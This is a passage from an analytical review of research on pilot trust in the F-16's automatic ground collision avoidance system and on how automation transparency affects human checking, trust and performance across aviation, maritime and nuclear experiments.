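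One theme was the chevrons, which the pilots disagreed about. Some said the chevrons made them aware of an approaching fly-up and gave them the chance to recover on their own first. Others feared that pilots would become more brazen, fly closer to the terrain and use the chevrons to gauge how near they were to hitting it. The 2016 article presents this worry about riskier flying as the researchers' own caution, but in the 2014 paper it appears as one side of a debate among the pilots. Koltai and colleagues call whether the chevrons should be on or off by default "a hotly debated topic", but they do not say how many pilots took each side.

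In the interviews, developmental test pilots, who test whether a new system works as designed, typically wanted the chevrons off by default. Operational test pilots, who judge how a system will serve in realistic missions, typically wanted them on. This split has two plausible explanations. Operational testers may know better what a squadron pilot needs at low level, in which case their support is good evidence for the display. Or they may value the chevrons because seeing the margin is useful in a fight, which is the use the other side feared. The interviews are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because a pilot could truthfully say "it helps me anticipate the fly-up" in either case.

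Koltai and colleagues suggest that squadron pilots may not need the chevrons if test pilots have already used them to calibrate their trust during development. This inference seems weak, because squadron pilots don't have the test pilots' experience, and someone who has never seen the system work has more to learn from a display than someone who has spent two years with it. Their other suggestion, that different groups of pilots may need different kinds of transparency, is easier to accept. Choosing a default is also a milder decision than choosing whether to include the chevrons at all, since a pilot who dislikes the default can presumably change it.

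Koltai and colleagues report that the chevrons appear at the left and right edges of the head-up display when the system detects a potential collision, and meet in the middle when 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground, which is when the fly-up begins. If so, a pilot in the earlier example of a 30-degree dive could not get below the usual comfort limit without triggering a recovery, and the chevrons would be of little use to a daring pilot. But the programme's manager said the fly-up begins later, with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. That also fits better with Niedober and colleagues, from the same research team, who treat the 1.5 seconds as an allowance for error. Koltai and colleagues probably confused the earliest acceptable fly-up with the usual one.

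Niedober and colleagues cite earlier research relevant to the pilots who wanted time for their own recovery. It found that even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently. The engineers concluded that no warning could be free of nuisance, because a warning two seconds ahead always comes before the 1.5-second limit. The chevrons would also have to appear that early for a pilot to react to them and pull up first. Two silent marks at the edge of the view probably annoy an alert pilot less than a voice saying "pull up", which may be why the test pilots did not describe them as a nuisance.

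### The pilot who flew lower

Koltai and colleagues also report, as the 2016 article does not, that three of the 15 test pilots said having Auto-GCAS would change the way pilots fly. Two of the three had known the system for a long time and had seen other pilots' flying change. One pilot said he had flown "lower more comfortably" because of it.

This is the most direct testimony in the interviews that a pilot has used up some of the safety margin. It deserves some weight because test pilots are trained to be suspicious of new equipment, and this one had little to gain by admitting it. But his remark is about Auto-GCAS as a whole. He did not say that he flew lower because of the chevrons, and he might have done the same with no display. The remark is also ambiguous. He may have flown lower than he once would have, or he may have flown the same low-level runs with less anxiety.

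We can infer very little from the proportion. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, three out of 15 would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent. They were not, and the three volunteered the comment in a questionnaire or an interview, so the other 12 did not necessarily disagree.

Koltai and colleagues offer two explanations for such behaviour. A pilot may have too much confidence in what the system can do, which is misuse in the ordinary sense. Or fighter pilots' culture of using every tool to their advantage may lead a pilot to exploit the system while fully understanding it. A display that gives better information about the limits of Auto-GCAS should restrain a pilot who overestimates the system, but it could help one who is looking for an advantage.

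The programme itself may have encouraged the second attitude. The researchers learned in interviews that combat systems often get money ahead of safety systems, and that some people in the Air Force believed that crashes into the ground "weed out the weak". The programme's supporters therefore presented Auto-GCAS to decision-makers and pilots as improving both combat and safety. Yet the same paper counts using the system "as a combat tool" as misuse. A pilot who had heard that Auto-GCAS would make him better in combat might understandably not realise this.

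### Fifteen engineers, and when to be told

In the same project, Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers, aged 26 to 59, and interviewed 12. Thirteen were flight test engineers, with between one and 20 years on the system. The paper includes nothing from them about the chevrons, but both they and the pilots answered a question about how much independence they would accept from Auto-GCAS.

The question used a ten-point scale devised by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1, the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 7, the computer does the whole job and then must tell the person what it did. At level 10, the computer acts if it decides to, and tells the person only if it decides they should know. Each respondent named the highest level they would be comfortable with.

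| Group | Question | Share choosing level 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Test pilots | Highest level you would be comfortable with | 64 per cent |
| Engineers | Highest level you would be comfortable with | 80 per cent |
| Engineers | What pilots would answer | 46 per cent |

Niedober and colleagues give the pilots' figure as 65 per cent. The difference is trivial, but neither figure is possible if all 15 pilots answered. Nine out of 14 would give 64 per cent. The pilots with the least exposure to Auto-GCAS gave the lowest ratings. Seeing the system work may make people more willing to accept a takeover, or pilots who disliked the idea may have avoided the programme.

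Niedober and colleagues take the agreement between the groups as a sign that the engineers understood the pilots, which is a little generous because fewer than half of the engineers predicted the answer that most pilots gave. The engineers were more likely to misjudge how much automation a fighter pilot would accept. At Level 7, the system alone decides when to act, and the pilots who accepted this had spent their careers being in control.

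Level 7 requires a report after the event but doesn't specify whether there should be a cue beforehand. The test pilots were naming the highest level they would accept, and a pilot who would be comfortable with level 7 may still prefer to see the fly-up coming, as some of the same pilots said they did. Their answers support a firm requirement to inform the pilot after a fly-up, but they don't settle whether most test pilots could do without the chevrons.

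Both groups also marked their trust on a graph, with the system's capability along the bottom and their trust up the side. A diagonal line represented perfect calibration, with overtrust above it and undertrust below. The eleven pilots who completed the graph tended to place themselves well below the line when they first encountered Auto-GCAS and just below it after experience with the system. The engineers' marks showed the same pattern. Both groups called the remaining gap healthy scepticism and regarded it as part of their profession.

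These graphs do not show that any pilot's trust was well calibrated, because the pilots supplied both coordinates. Each mark compares a pilot's trust with that pilot's own opinion of the system. If a pilot believed that Auto-GCAS never failed and trusted it completely, that pilot's mark would fall exactly on the line. To measure calibration, researchers would need an independent estimate of the system's capability in the conditions the pilot had in mind.

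One engineer, when asked to guess where pilots would fall on the graph, marked two points, one for trust that the system would save the aircraft and one for trust that it would not interfere with the mission. A pilot can easily have one kind of trust without the other. Pilots who trust Auto-GCAS not to interfere will leave it on, as the designers wanted, but those who trust it to save the aircraft every time may fly lower. Most of the published results use a single rating of "trust", which combines an attitude that makes flying safer with one that could make it more dangerous.

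### Pilots in the squadrons

The test pilots had helped to develop Auto-GCAS and knew far more about it than the squadron pilots who would use it. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the test pilots' answers too favourable. The test pilots expected squadron pilots to differ from them, contrasting an older generation that flew by feel with a "Nintendo" generation that had grown up with automation and would accept it more easily. If they were right, squadron pilots should be less inclined to switch the system off and perhaps more inclined to rely on it.

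In *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots online about their attitudes to the system and various psychological factors. Trust was associated with three kinds of influence already known from laboratory research: human factors, learned trust (what a person has come to believe about a system through experience or reputation) and the situation.

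Only about 12 per cent of the pilots, or roughly 17 people, said that they had experienced an activation. The rest had never experienced one, so their trust in the recovery came from training, other pilots' stories and whatever the system showed them on ordinary flights. The chevrons may be the only thing these pilots have ever seen Auto-GCAS do. A few low passes in which the chevrons appear, close part of the way and move apart again could teach a pilot that the system is working and follows the terrain sensibly. The same passes could also teach the pilot how much room is left, and it is hard to see how training could give the first lesson without some of the second.

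A survey of this kind cannot show what causes trust. If pilots who understood when the system activates also trusted it more, understanding might have produced the trust. But pilots who already liked the system might have made more effort to learn about it, or confident people might give high ratings on both questions. Pilots with strong opinions, in either direction, may also have been more likely to reply.

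In 2017 Ho and colleagues published first-year results from field interviews with F-16 pilots who were using Auto-GCAS in service. The pilots said that the anticipation cue (the chevrons) could change how they fly, and the researchers called for more work on transparency. Squadron pilots therefore shared a concern that test pilots had raised, which makes it harder to dismiss as a disagreement between two schools of testing.

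However, a cue that changes how pilots fly is not necessarily harmful, since one such change is pulling up early on seeing the chevrons close. Users' accounts make the designers' assumption that people would fly exactly as before look doubtful, but they do not establish whether the net change is for the worse.

### What pilots expect of a system that avoids other aircraft

The Air Force has also developed an Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto-ACAS), which predicts the paths of nearby aircraft and takes control if two fighters are about to collide. Interviewers asked 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots at 11 units about the ground collision systems already on their aircraft. At the end of the interview, the pilots read a short description of Auto-ACAS and said what would be the biggest barrier to trusting it. Auto-ACAS had been flight-tested by then but was not yet in squadron use.

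Pilots worried most that the system would interfere with their flying. Fighter pilots deliberately fly close together to practise dogfighting or to inspect a colleague's aircraft for battle damage, and they did not want software to separate them. Some F-22 pilots thought the system could put them at a tactical disadvantage. Others feared that in close formation an automatic manoeuvre to avoid one aircraft might send them into another. They also doubted the reliability of the data links the system depends on, particularly when the other aircraft does not carry the same equipment.

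Few of these fears apply to Auto-GCAS, because the ground doesn't move and pilots rarely need to fly within a second of hitting it. Another aircraft may move unpredictably, and pilots often fly near it on purpose. Pilots using an air collision system would therefore have a legitimate reason to want a margin display, since they need to know how close they can fly without setting the system off. With Auto-GCAS, wanting to know this looks like the beginning of misuse. A rule against margin displays based only on the chevrons would be a poor fit for a system whose users have to work near its threshold.

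Pilots also needed to know more than the margin. The interviewers asked about Auto-ACAS and a proposed robotic wingman together, and the barriers to trust across the two included not knowing a system's intent, function, status and limitations. Status matters more for Auto-ACAS than for Auto-GCAS because its protection can vary from one neighbouring aircraft to the next. A pilot might have full protection against the F-16 on the left and much less against a visiting aircraft on the right, and a pair of converging marks could not show that difference.

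After the interviews, most of the pilots talked to an expert on the system, who showed them a video of a successful test in which two aircraft passed at high speed and close range. According to the interviewers, the pilots' trust rose almost at once. The interviewers recommended showing videos in training, including recordings of failures, because seeing only successes could make people with little experience trust the system too much. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that stated trust can change a lot in a few minutes without any change to the system. A high score on a trust questionnaire may therefore partly reflect which video pilots saw most recently.

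### How much weight the testimony can bear

The researchers had good reason to use interviews. Most studies of trust in automation take place in laboratories, where participants who rely on a faulty system lose some points or a little time. These interviews concerned a real system, with people whose lives depend on it. Students at a desktop simulator could not have reported that operational and developmental testers disagree about a default setting, that pilots worry about formation flying, or why a squadron pilot would turn the system off. Pilots are the best source on that last point, because the decision is theirs and a flight recording would show only that the switch had moved.

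Pilots also have reason to be careful about what they say, because flying below an authorised height is a disciplinary matter. A pilot who has done it has little incentive to admit it in a recorded interview arranged through Air Force contacts. Niedober and colleagues disclose that the research team had working relationships with the organisations running Auto-GCAS. These relationships gave the team access to a closed community but may also have discouraged complaints. If pilots do not report risky flying, that is therefore weak evidence that it does not happen.

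Pilots may also fail to see the behaviour in themselves. Koltai and colleagues noticed that several test pilots praised Auto-GCAS as a benefit to their colleagues without mentioning that it might save their own lives. Nearly all had known someone who died by flying into the ground, but one said that a pilot does not take off thinking he is going to crash. Pilots who think of crashes as something that happens to others may think of overconfidence the same way. Interviewers could learn more by asking what pilots have seen in their squadron, though some of the answers would be hearsay.

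The researchers heard many rumours about Auto-GCAS, including one that it did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed was carrying it. Some pilots believed they had flown Auto-GCAS when they had flown a different system, an understandable mistake after thirty years of prototypes with similar names and acronyms. If pilots can be wrong about which system they flew, a statement such as "I understand when it will activate" needs checking too, because agreeing with it measures confidence. To test understanding directly, an interviewer could describe several dives, ask the pilot when the fly-up would start in each, and compare the answers with the times the software calculates.

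Height above the ground is even harder to remember. Pilots flying fast at low level have little attention to spare for how many metres they clear a ridge by, and they might not notice a change of 50 metres spread over a year of flights. Yet 50 metres would be a large part of the clearance left when a fly-up starts. The test pilot who felt more comfortable lower down could describe that feeling accurately and still not know how much lower he had flown, which only his flight recordings could show.

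## Experiments with automation that advises

A flight recording would show how low a pilot flew with the chevrons, but not how low the same pilot would have flown without them. Researchers can compare the two in an experiment, because they decide what each participant sees. Many researchers have studied automation that recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. Auto-GCAS instead begins a fly-up whether or not the pilot agrees, so these results apply to it only indirectly. But they show how people's checking, trust and choices change when they can see more of how a machine works.

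### A diversion planner for airline pilots

Nhut Ho and Joseph Lyons, who had both studied pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS, also worked on an experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, describes the experiment, in which 12 airline pilots used the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, software that recommends where to send an aircraft that cannot land at its destination. The planner compares runways within 200 nautical miles based on weather, runway length, crosswind, terrain and the state of the aircraft, and recommends the one with the lowest risk.

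Each pilot sat at a simulated ground station and had to find runways for six aircraft under time pressure. All but one had more than 10,000 hours of flying experience. They worked through six scenarios, two at each of three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, they saw only the recommended runway and basic facts about it. The middle level added the planner's estimate of the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 55 per cent. The highest level added the reasons for that estimate. The pilots could call up the underlying weather reports and airport charts at every level, so only the explanation changed.

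In each scenario, three aircraft had a good option, with an 80 to 100 per cent chance of landing at the first attempt. The best option for the other three had a 40 to 65 per cent chance. A failed attempt meant a go-around, in which the crew abandons the approach and tries again, so a low chance of landing at the first attempt did not mean a crash was likely.

| What the pilots did | Recommendation only | Estimated chance shown, with or without reasons |
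|---|---|---|
| Checked the underlying data, low-risk aircraft | about 62 per cent | 28–34 per cent |
| Checked the underlying data, high-risk aircraft | 65 per cent | 41–44 per cent |
| Looked at other airports, low-risk aircraft | 74 per cent | 37–38 per cent |
| Looked at other airports, high-risk aircraft | 73 per cent | 76–78 per cent |

The pilots rated their trust highest when they could see the reasons and lowest when they saw only the recommendation. They checked less when the percentage was shown, but adding the reasons did not change their checking further. The reasons therefore seem to have affected the pilots' stated trust in the planner more than their use of it.

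Sadler and colleagues also report in their abstract that agreement with the planner rose with transparency, but the effect was not significant in their statistical test. Pilots accepted between 73 and 95 per cent of recommendations, depending on the condition, which left little room for an increase. Sadler and colleagues write in the results that pilots agreed more often when risk was high, but in the discussion that they agreed less often. The discussion is probably right, because when the reasons were displayed, seven of the 12 pilots accepted every low-risk recommendation and only two accepted every high-risk one.

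Whether less checking is good depends partly on what the pilots did with the time. Without the percentage, they checked high-risk and low-risk aircraft about equally often, so they had apparently not worked out from the raw data which were high-risk. With it, they looked for alternatives for about three-quarters of the high-risk aircraft and little more than a third of the others. That seems a sensible way to divide the effort with six aircraft to land.

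However, the experiment could not measure the harm of leaving advice unchecked, because the planner always recommended the best option by its own measure of risk. Checking its advice was therefore wasted effort, and rejecting it was always a mistake. If one recommendation in 20 had been wrong and a check always exposed the error, pilots who checked 65 per cent of recommendations would have missed 1.75 errors in every 100 recommendations, while those who checked 30 per cent would have missed 3.5.

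That might be acceptable if the time saved prevented worse mistakes elsewhere, but much less so if the display reassured pilots when the planner was wrong. An out-of-date weather report could produce both a bad recommendation and a high percentage, and the pilot would see no reason to check further. The chevrons have the same weakness because the same software controls them and times the fly-up.

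The pilots did not learn much about the planner from the reasons either. After the experiment, one pilot suggested a decision method for it that was essentially the one it already used.

### Better judgement or more compliance

A display can improve people's decisions in two ways. It can help them tell good advice from bad, or it can simply make them follow more of it. Suppose a machine recommends one of two options and is right with probability $r$. Let $c$ be the share of correct recommendations that people accept, and $w$ the share of wrong ones that they accept. The share of decisions that turn out right is then

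$$A = rc + (1-r)(1-w).$$

With $r = 0.9$, $c = 0.8$ and $w = 0.6$, people decide correctly 76 per cent of the time. If a new display makes them accept all advice more readily, raising $c$ to 0.9 and $w$ to 0.7, they decide correctly 84 per cent of the time, even though they accept more bad advice. Whenever the machine is right more often than not, greater compliance alone will make a display seem to improve judgement. Researchers can tell greater compliance from better judgement only if the advice is sometimes wrong and they report $c$ and $w$ separately.

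Some tests of the SAT model, which divides transparency into an agent's current state and plans, its reasoning, and its projections, do meet this requirement. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants managed a group of unmanned vehicles while a software agent proposed plans. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used a similar task, the defence of a military base. Among the 17 experiments reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), this line of work provides the best evidence for transparency. As the agent showed more information, participants accepted more of the correct plans and rejected more of the incorrect ones, and greater compliance cannot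 explain both changes.

The other tests are less convincing. Wright and colleagues ran two experiments on a military supervisory task in 2015. According to Skraaning and colleagues, performance sometimes improved as the model predicted and sometimes did not follow the predicted order of levels. Guznov and colleagues (2020) had participants supervise a robot that kept leaving its track. In one condition the robot reported what it had detected and what it was doing about it, and in another it added the purpose, such as avoiding a collision. The extra information made no difference to situation awareness or performance. Participants reported more workload, mainly on the physical effort scale, possibly because they had more text to read.

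Skraaning and colleagues also object that the tests differ too much to count as tests of one model. Designers put the same kind of information at different levels in different displays, and sometimes at more than one level in the same display, even within the laboratory that devised the model. The tests also had no baseline condition without transparency, so they cannot show how showing the first piece of information compares with showing none, which is the comparison that matters for the chevrons.

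The tests are also difficult to apply to Auto-GCAS because its chevrons show a projection without the reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that all 17 experiments in their review added information cumulatively, so a participant who saw a projection usually saw the reasoning as well. If participants did better at the highest level, the projection might have helped them by itself, or only because they already knew the reasons behind it.

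In a more recent experiment, *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separately varied the amount of information about unmanned vehicles and whether the system recommended one of them. Most earlier experiments had combined the two. The extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although the researchers had expected it to help most without one. Participants without a recommendation seemed to study the information more closely, but it didn't improve their decisions. People may find it easier to use such information to judge a proposal than to work out an answer from scratch, and the chevrons give the pilot no proposal to judge.

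### A steering aid that was sometimes wrong

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave psychology students a simulated ship and an aid called Caskade, which advised turning left or right to avoid another vessel. The students had eight seconds to choose a turn. The collision regulations they had learned normally required turning right to pass behind the other ship, so correct advice to turn left could look wrong.

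In the first experiment, 72 students received 32 pieces of advice to turn, four of them wrong. Pharmer and colleagues told the students beforehand that Caskade's advice was based on the regulations as well as safety and efficiency. An earlier version had not included the regulations, and students using it had followed only 48 per cent of its correct advice to turn left. With the new version and instructions, students followed 61 per cent. They also followed less of the wrong advice, 68 per cent compared with 85 per cent in the earlier experiment.

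In the formula, $c$ went up and $w$ went down, as they should if judgement improves. The comparison is weak, though, because the algorithm had changed along with the instructions, the two groups were in different experiments, and each student met only four wrong recommendations. Pharmer and colleagues also contradict themselves about safety, first reporting that the ships passed at safer distances than in the earlier experiment, then concluding in their general discussion that the distances were equivalent.

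In the second experiment, half of the 56 students saw Caskade's confidence beside each recommendation and the other half did not. This time, eight of the 32 turn recommendations were wrong, and Caskade's confidence was lower on harder problems.

| Difficulty of the problem | Confidence shown | Share of advice that was right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Medium | 70–74 per cent | 73 per cent |
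| Hard | 65–69 per cent | 59 per cent |

The confidence figures did not help. Students who saw them followed 76 per cent of the right advice and 61 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 75 and 51 per cent for students who did not. Neither difference was statistically significant. From these rates, the formula gives about 67 per cent right decisions with the figures and 68 per cent without them.

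One possible reason is that Caskade's stated confidence varied by at most 15 percentage points between easy and hard problems, while its accuracy varied by 41. A student who saw "67 per cent" had little reason to suspect that the advice was barely better than a coin toss. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a badly scaled display than against showing confidence at all. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also found no gain in accuracy from confidence information in a task with unmanned vehicles, although other information about the automation did help.

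The results on wrong advice are also hard to interpret. Students who followed it passed 56 to 58 pixels from the other ship on the screen, while those who rejected it passed about 21 pixels away. "Wrong" meant the opposite of the turn with the best combined score for safety, efficiency and the regulations, so wrong advice could still have been safe. The large gap might also be due to an error in the published figures. Either way, the experiment does not show that students became safer by rejecting bad advice.

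Pharmer and colleagues found that trust predicted behaviour poorly. In the first experiment, students' rated trust correlated at 0.45 with how often they followed the aid, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, in which some participants received more reliable advice than others, found that trust depended on reliability rather than on transparency. If trust predicts behaviour just as poorly in fighter pilots, we can learn rather little about how they fly with Auto-GCAS from their ratings of trust in it.

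### When more information made operators worse

The automatic protections in nuclear power stations do nothing until the plant nears a limit, so in that respect they resemble Auto-GCAS more than a diversion planner does. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) reported three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope plant simulators. In the first two, they made the plant's local automation visible, including its controllers, its protections and the interlocks that block an action until it is safe. The displays showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, and the crews also heard spoken messages about it.

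According to van de Merwe and colleagues' summary, these changes helped crews respond faster to disturbances, notice more deviations and achieve more of their goals, and crews found the work less complex. Messages about what had failed did not improve situation awareness in the first experiment. In the second, the messages also explained why, and operators rated their own situation awareness higher, though they may only have become more confident.

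In the third experiment, automation carried out whole procedures, including a cold start-up of the reactor. Two extra screens showed operators the automation's current step, what it had done so far and any alerts. Operators with these screens noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less plant information than those without them. The screens did not change operators' workload, awareness or achievement of goals.

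Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators had trouble watching the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention. This is plausible, but Skraaning and Jamieson changed both the kind of automation and where its information appeared, so the experiment cannot show which change caused the harm. The placement of Auto-GCAS's chevrons is encouraging because they lie over the pilot's view ahead. A separate screen with the terrain scan and the projected fly-up would be much more like the display that failed.

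### What the reviews add up to

Reviewers have mostly sorted and counted results rather than pooled them. In 2020 Bhaskara and colleagues examined five experiments and found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, though more transparency did not consistently improve performance. Adella Bhaskara covered similar material for the Australian defence department in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. Van de Merwe and colleagues began with 1,575 papers and kept 17 experiments, mostly on military tasks. They did not calculate average effects because many papers reported too few statistics.

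| Outcome | What van de Merwe and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging proposals | Better or unchanged, and worse in no experiment |
| Speed in responding to proposals | Slower in one experiment, faster in two, unchanged in one |
| Mental workload | Higher in two experiments, otherwise unchanged or lower |
| Situation awareness | Better or unchanged in the nine experiments that measured it |
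| Trust | Outside the scope of the review |

These results are favourable, but the experiments had between 10 and 176 participants, and 12 of the 17 used students or other people without experience of the job. The measures are also inconsistent. In one experiment on helicopters and drones, awareness improved when researchers tested it with questions about the situation but not when participants rated it themselves. Researchers also disagree about whether checking is good. Van de Merwe and colleagues list the airline pilots' reduced checking in a passage concluding that transparency improves performance, but count the nuclear operators' reduced checking as a decline in performance.

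Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a meta-analysis in 2023, but Pharmer and colleagues, who include Wickens, describe its findings on transparency in two incompatible ways. In their introduction, they report that transparency has a large effect on accuracy and a medium effect on speed, and that it increases situation awareness and dependence on the automation. In their discussion, they report a medium to large effect on compliance and only a small to medium effect on accuracy. The second version is more worrying, because we would expect a larger effect on compliance than on accuracy if people were following more advice without judging it much better. Neither version includes an estimate for trust or workload.

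Tatasciore and colleagues report a standardised effect of 0.43 on accuracy in their own earlier experiments. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The result fits the more modest of the two descriptions, but it comes from one research group and mostly one kind of task.

The literature is still growing, but the number of studies does not mean the question is settled. *Explainable AI for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) brings together 100 studies on human performance, interface design and regulation. Linköping University's *Explain yourself*, a project on transparent automation for safety-critical work, started from the premise that there were too few empirical findings to draw stable conclusions.

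### A collision avoidance system for ships

The closest advisory counterpart to Auto-GCAS is an autonomous system that keeps ships from colliding or running aground. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested what a human supervisor needs to see of such a system. Their participants were 34 nautical navigators, who knew the work, unlike the participants in most of this research.

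According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information people use to avoid collisions. They then designed the display in workshops with five navigators. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as layers showing what the system has perceived, how it has reasoned, what it has decided and what it plans to do.

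The navigators interpreted 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, at four levels of transparency. Greater transparency improved their situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic made the task harder, but with more transparency the navigators understood the system's reasoning well even in complex situations.

They also took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. On a ship this may not matter, because a supervisor often has minutes to decide whether to intervene. The researchers advise developers to be careful when extending transparency to time-critical uses.

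The navigators interpreted a system's decisions but did not steer ships, so the experiment measured understanding rather than safety. Someone may fully understand a bad manoeuvre and still not stop it. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, including van de Merwe (2024), observed a tendency towards passive decision-making when they added layers of information. Awareness did not improve evenly in their experiment either, although participants liked the layers that helped them foresee what would happen next. The test pilots liked the chevrons for the same reason, but neither preference is good evidence of safety.

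### What applies to a fly-up

The findings about the burden of reading apply most directly to Auto-GCAS, and they support leaving reasons off the head-up display. Even the fastest of these tasks, in which Caskade's users had eight seconds, was slow compared with a fly-up. Researchers have also tested some displays only on frozen situations. In *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, Berning found that ten participants understood an automated controller better when it showed more information, but left changing and time-critical traffic to later research.

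Explaining the system in advance avoids this problem. The instructions in Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment may have improved judgement, while the figures on the screen in the second did not. The evidence is thin, but it is consistent with Lyons's view that training is a good way to explain how a machine reaches its decisions.

The results on accepting and rejecting advice apply much less to fly-ups. A pilot does not approve a fly-up, and the closest he or she can come to rejecting one is to interrupt it after it has started. At that point, the designers want something close to compliance with every fly-up, because an unnecessary one usually wastes a few seconds and spoils a manoeuvre, while interrupting a necessary one could lead to a crash. The chevrons would therefore do some good even if they only made pilots less likely to fight the recovery and did not improve their judgement.

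Lyons and colleagues were worried about what pilots do while the system is still idle. The closest result comes from the airline pilots, who checked the data behind low-risk recommendations about half as often when they saw a reassuring percentage. A fighter pilot who sees the chevrons well apart, or does not see them at all, might likewise spend less time looking at the ground. But the airline pilots were managing six aircraft from a desk, and the checks they skipped took several steps through a menu. Looking out of the window is easier, and a pilot flying low has a strong reason to keep doing it.

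The experiments provide even less evidence on whether pilots would deliberately fly closer to the ground. Caskade's users did have to balance safety against efficiency, and when its advice was right they passed the other ship at about the same distance with or without the confidence figures. But they could choose only between a narrow and a wide turn, so they could not have used the display to reduce the distance by small amounts, and they lost only points for a near miss. None of these tasks rewarded waiting until the automation was about to take over, as combat might reward a pilot who watches the chevrons come together.

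## Experiments with automation that takes or hands over control

During an Auto-GCAS fly-up, control passes from the pilot to the software and back within seconds, so experiments in which a person and a machine exchange control resemble it more closely than experiments in which the machine only gives advice. This is true even when the machine is just a car's cruise control. Researchers can also use these experiments to observe people resisting a machine's actions, or putting off a decision because they expect the machine to act.

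### Army pilots and a panel that showed the threshold

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flying hours, at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. In a desktop simulation, the pilots did four jobs at once. They put out warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a drifting circle on a target and balanced the fuel in two tanks. Software could take over any of these jobs when a computer model estimated that the pilot's workload had risen above an upper threshold, and hand it back when the estimate fell below a lower one. The software did each job about as well as a novice or slightly better, so handing everything over was not always wise.

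Each pilot completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of two displays and two methods of transfer. The opaque display showed only a row of switches for the automated jobs. The transparent display added a panel that plotted the estimated workload against the thresholds and let the pilot adjust, to some extent, how the system made its decisions. In the voluntary sessions, a switch changed colour to suggest a transfer, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the forced sessions, the software made the transfer, and the pilot could not refuse or reverse it.

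Like the chevrons, the panel was a margin display, because a pilot could watch the estimate rise towards the line at which the software would act. Of the four sessions, the one with the panel and forced transfers most resembles a fly-up with chevrons, although a fighter pilot can interrupt a fly-up.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and reduced situation awareness, while voluntary transfers improved awareness and trust. They rank the opaque display with voluntary transfers best and the transparent display with forced transfers worst. They advise the Army to use opaque displays by default in demanding phases of flight. Several of the study's average scores contradict these conclusions, which would otherwise be a serious finding against the chevrons.

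| Average score (higher is better) | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at multitasking | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light task | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Perceiving the current state | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehending it | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projecting what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

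The confusion probably arises because Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the performance scores before the analysis, so that a higher number would always mean a higher workload. Their table therefore lists multitasking efficiency as −0.62 and −0.64 with the opaque display, and −0.76 and −0.83 with the transparent one, which means that pilots multitasked better with the transparent display. The displays differed significantly on only two workload measures, multitasking and the warning-light task. The pilots' own ratings of workload stayed between 60 and 62 on a 100-point scale in all four sessions.

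The scores for projection were never reversed, and they too were much higher with the panel. The discussion nevertheless reports better projection with the opaque display, but one passage in the conclusion says that transparency supported projection. The table could be wrong instead of the interpretation. Until someone determines which is wrong, the study is poor evidence that showing pilots the state of automation overloads them.

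The effect of the panel on workload and awareness also depended on how control changed hands, although no single workload measure showed this after correction for the number of tests. The interaction was clearest in the projection scores, which the panel raised by 0.51 when transfers were forced and by only 0.18 when they were voluntary. This makes sense, because a pilot who cannot refuse a transfer has more to gain from seeing it coming. However, one of the sample projection questions was about how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which has little to do with anticipating a takeover. Comprehension fell by 0.13 with the panel in the forced sessions and by only 0.03 in the voluntary ones, so looking ahead may have made the pilots understand the present less well.

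The case for voluntary transfers is stronger. With them, comprehension was higher whichever display the pilots had, and scores on the radio task were also higher. Part of the gain in comprehension may be trivial, since one question was about which jobs the software had recently handled, and pilots who had flicked the switches themselves would know. Trust questionnaires showed no reliable difference. Eye tracking showed that when the software was managing the fuel, pilots spent 18 to 33 per cent of their viewing time on that job in the forced sessions and 12 to 14 per cent in the voluntary ones. Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra watching as distrust, but it may simply have been prudent, since the software scored about 80 per cent.

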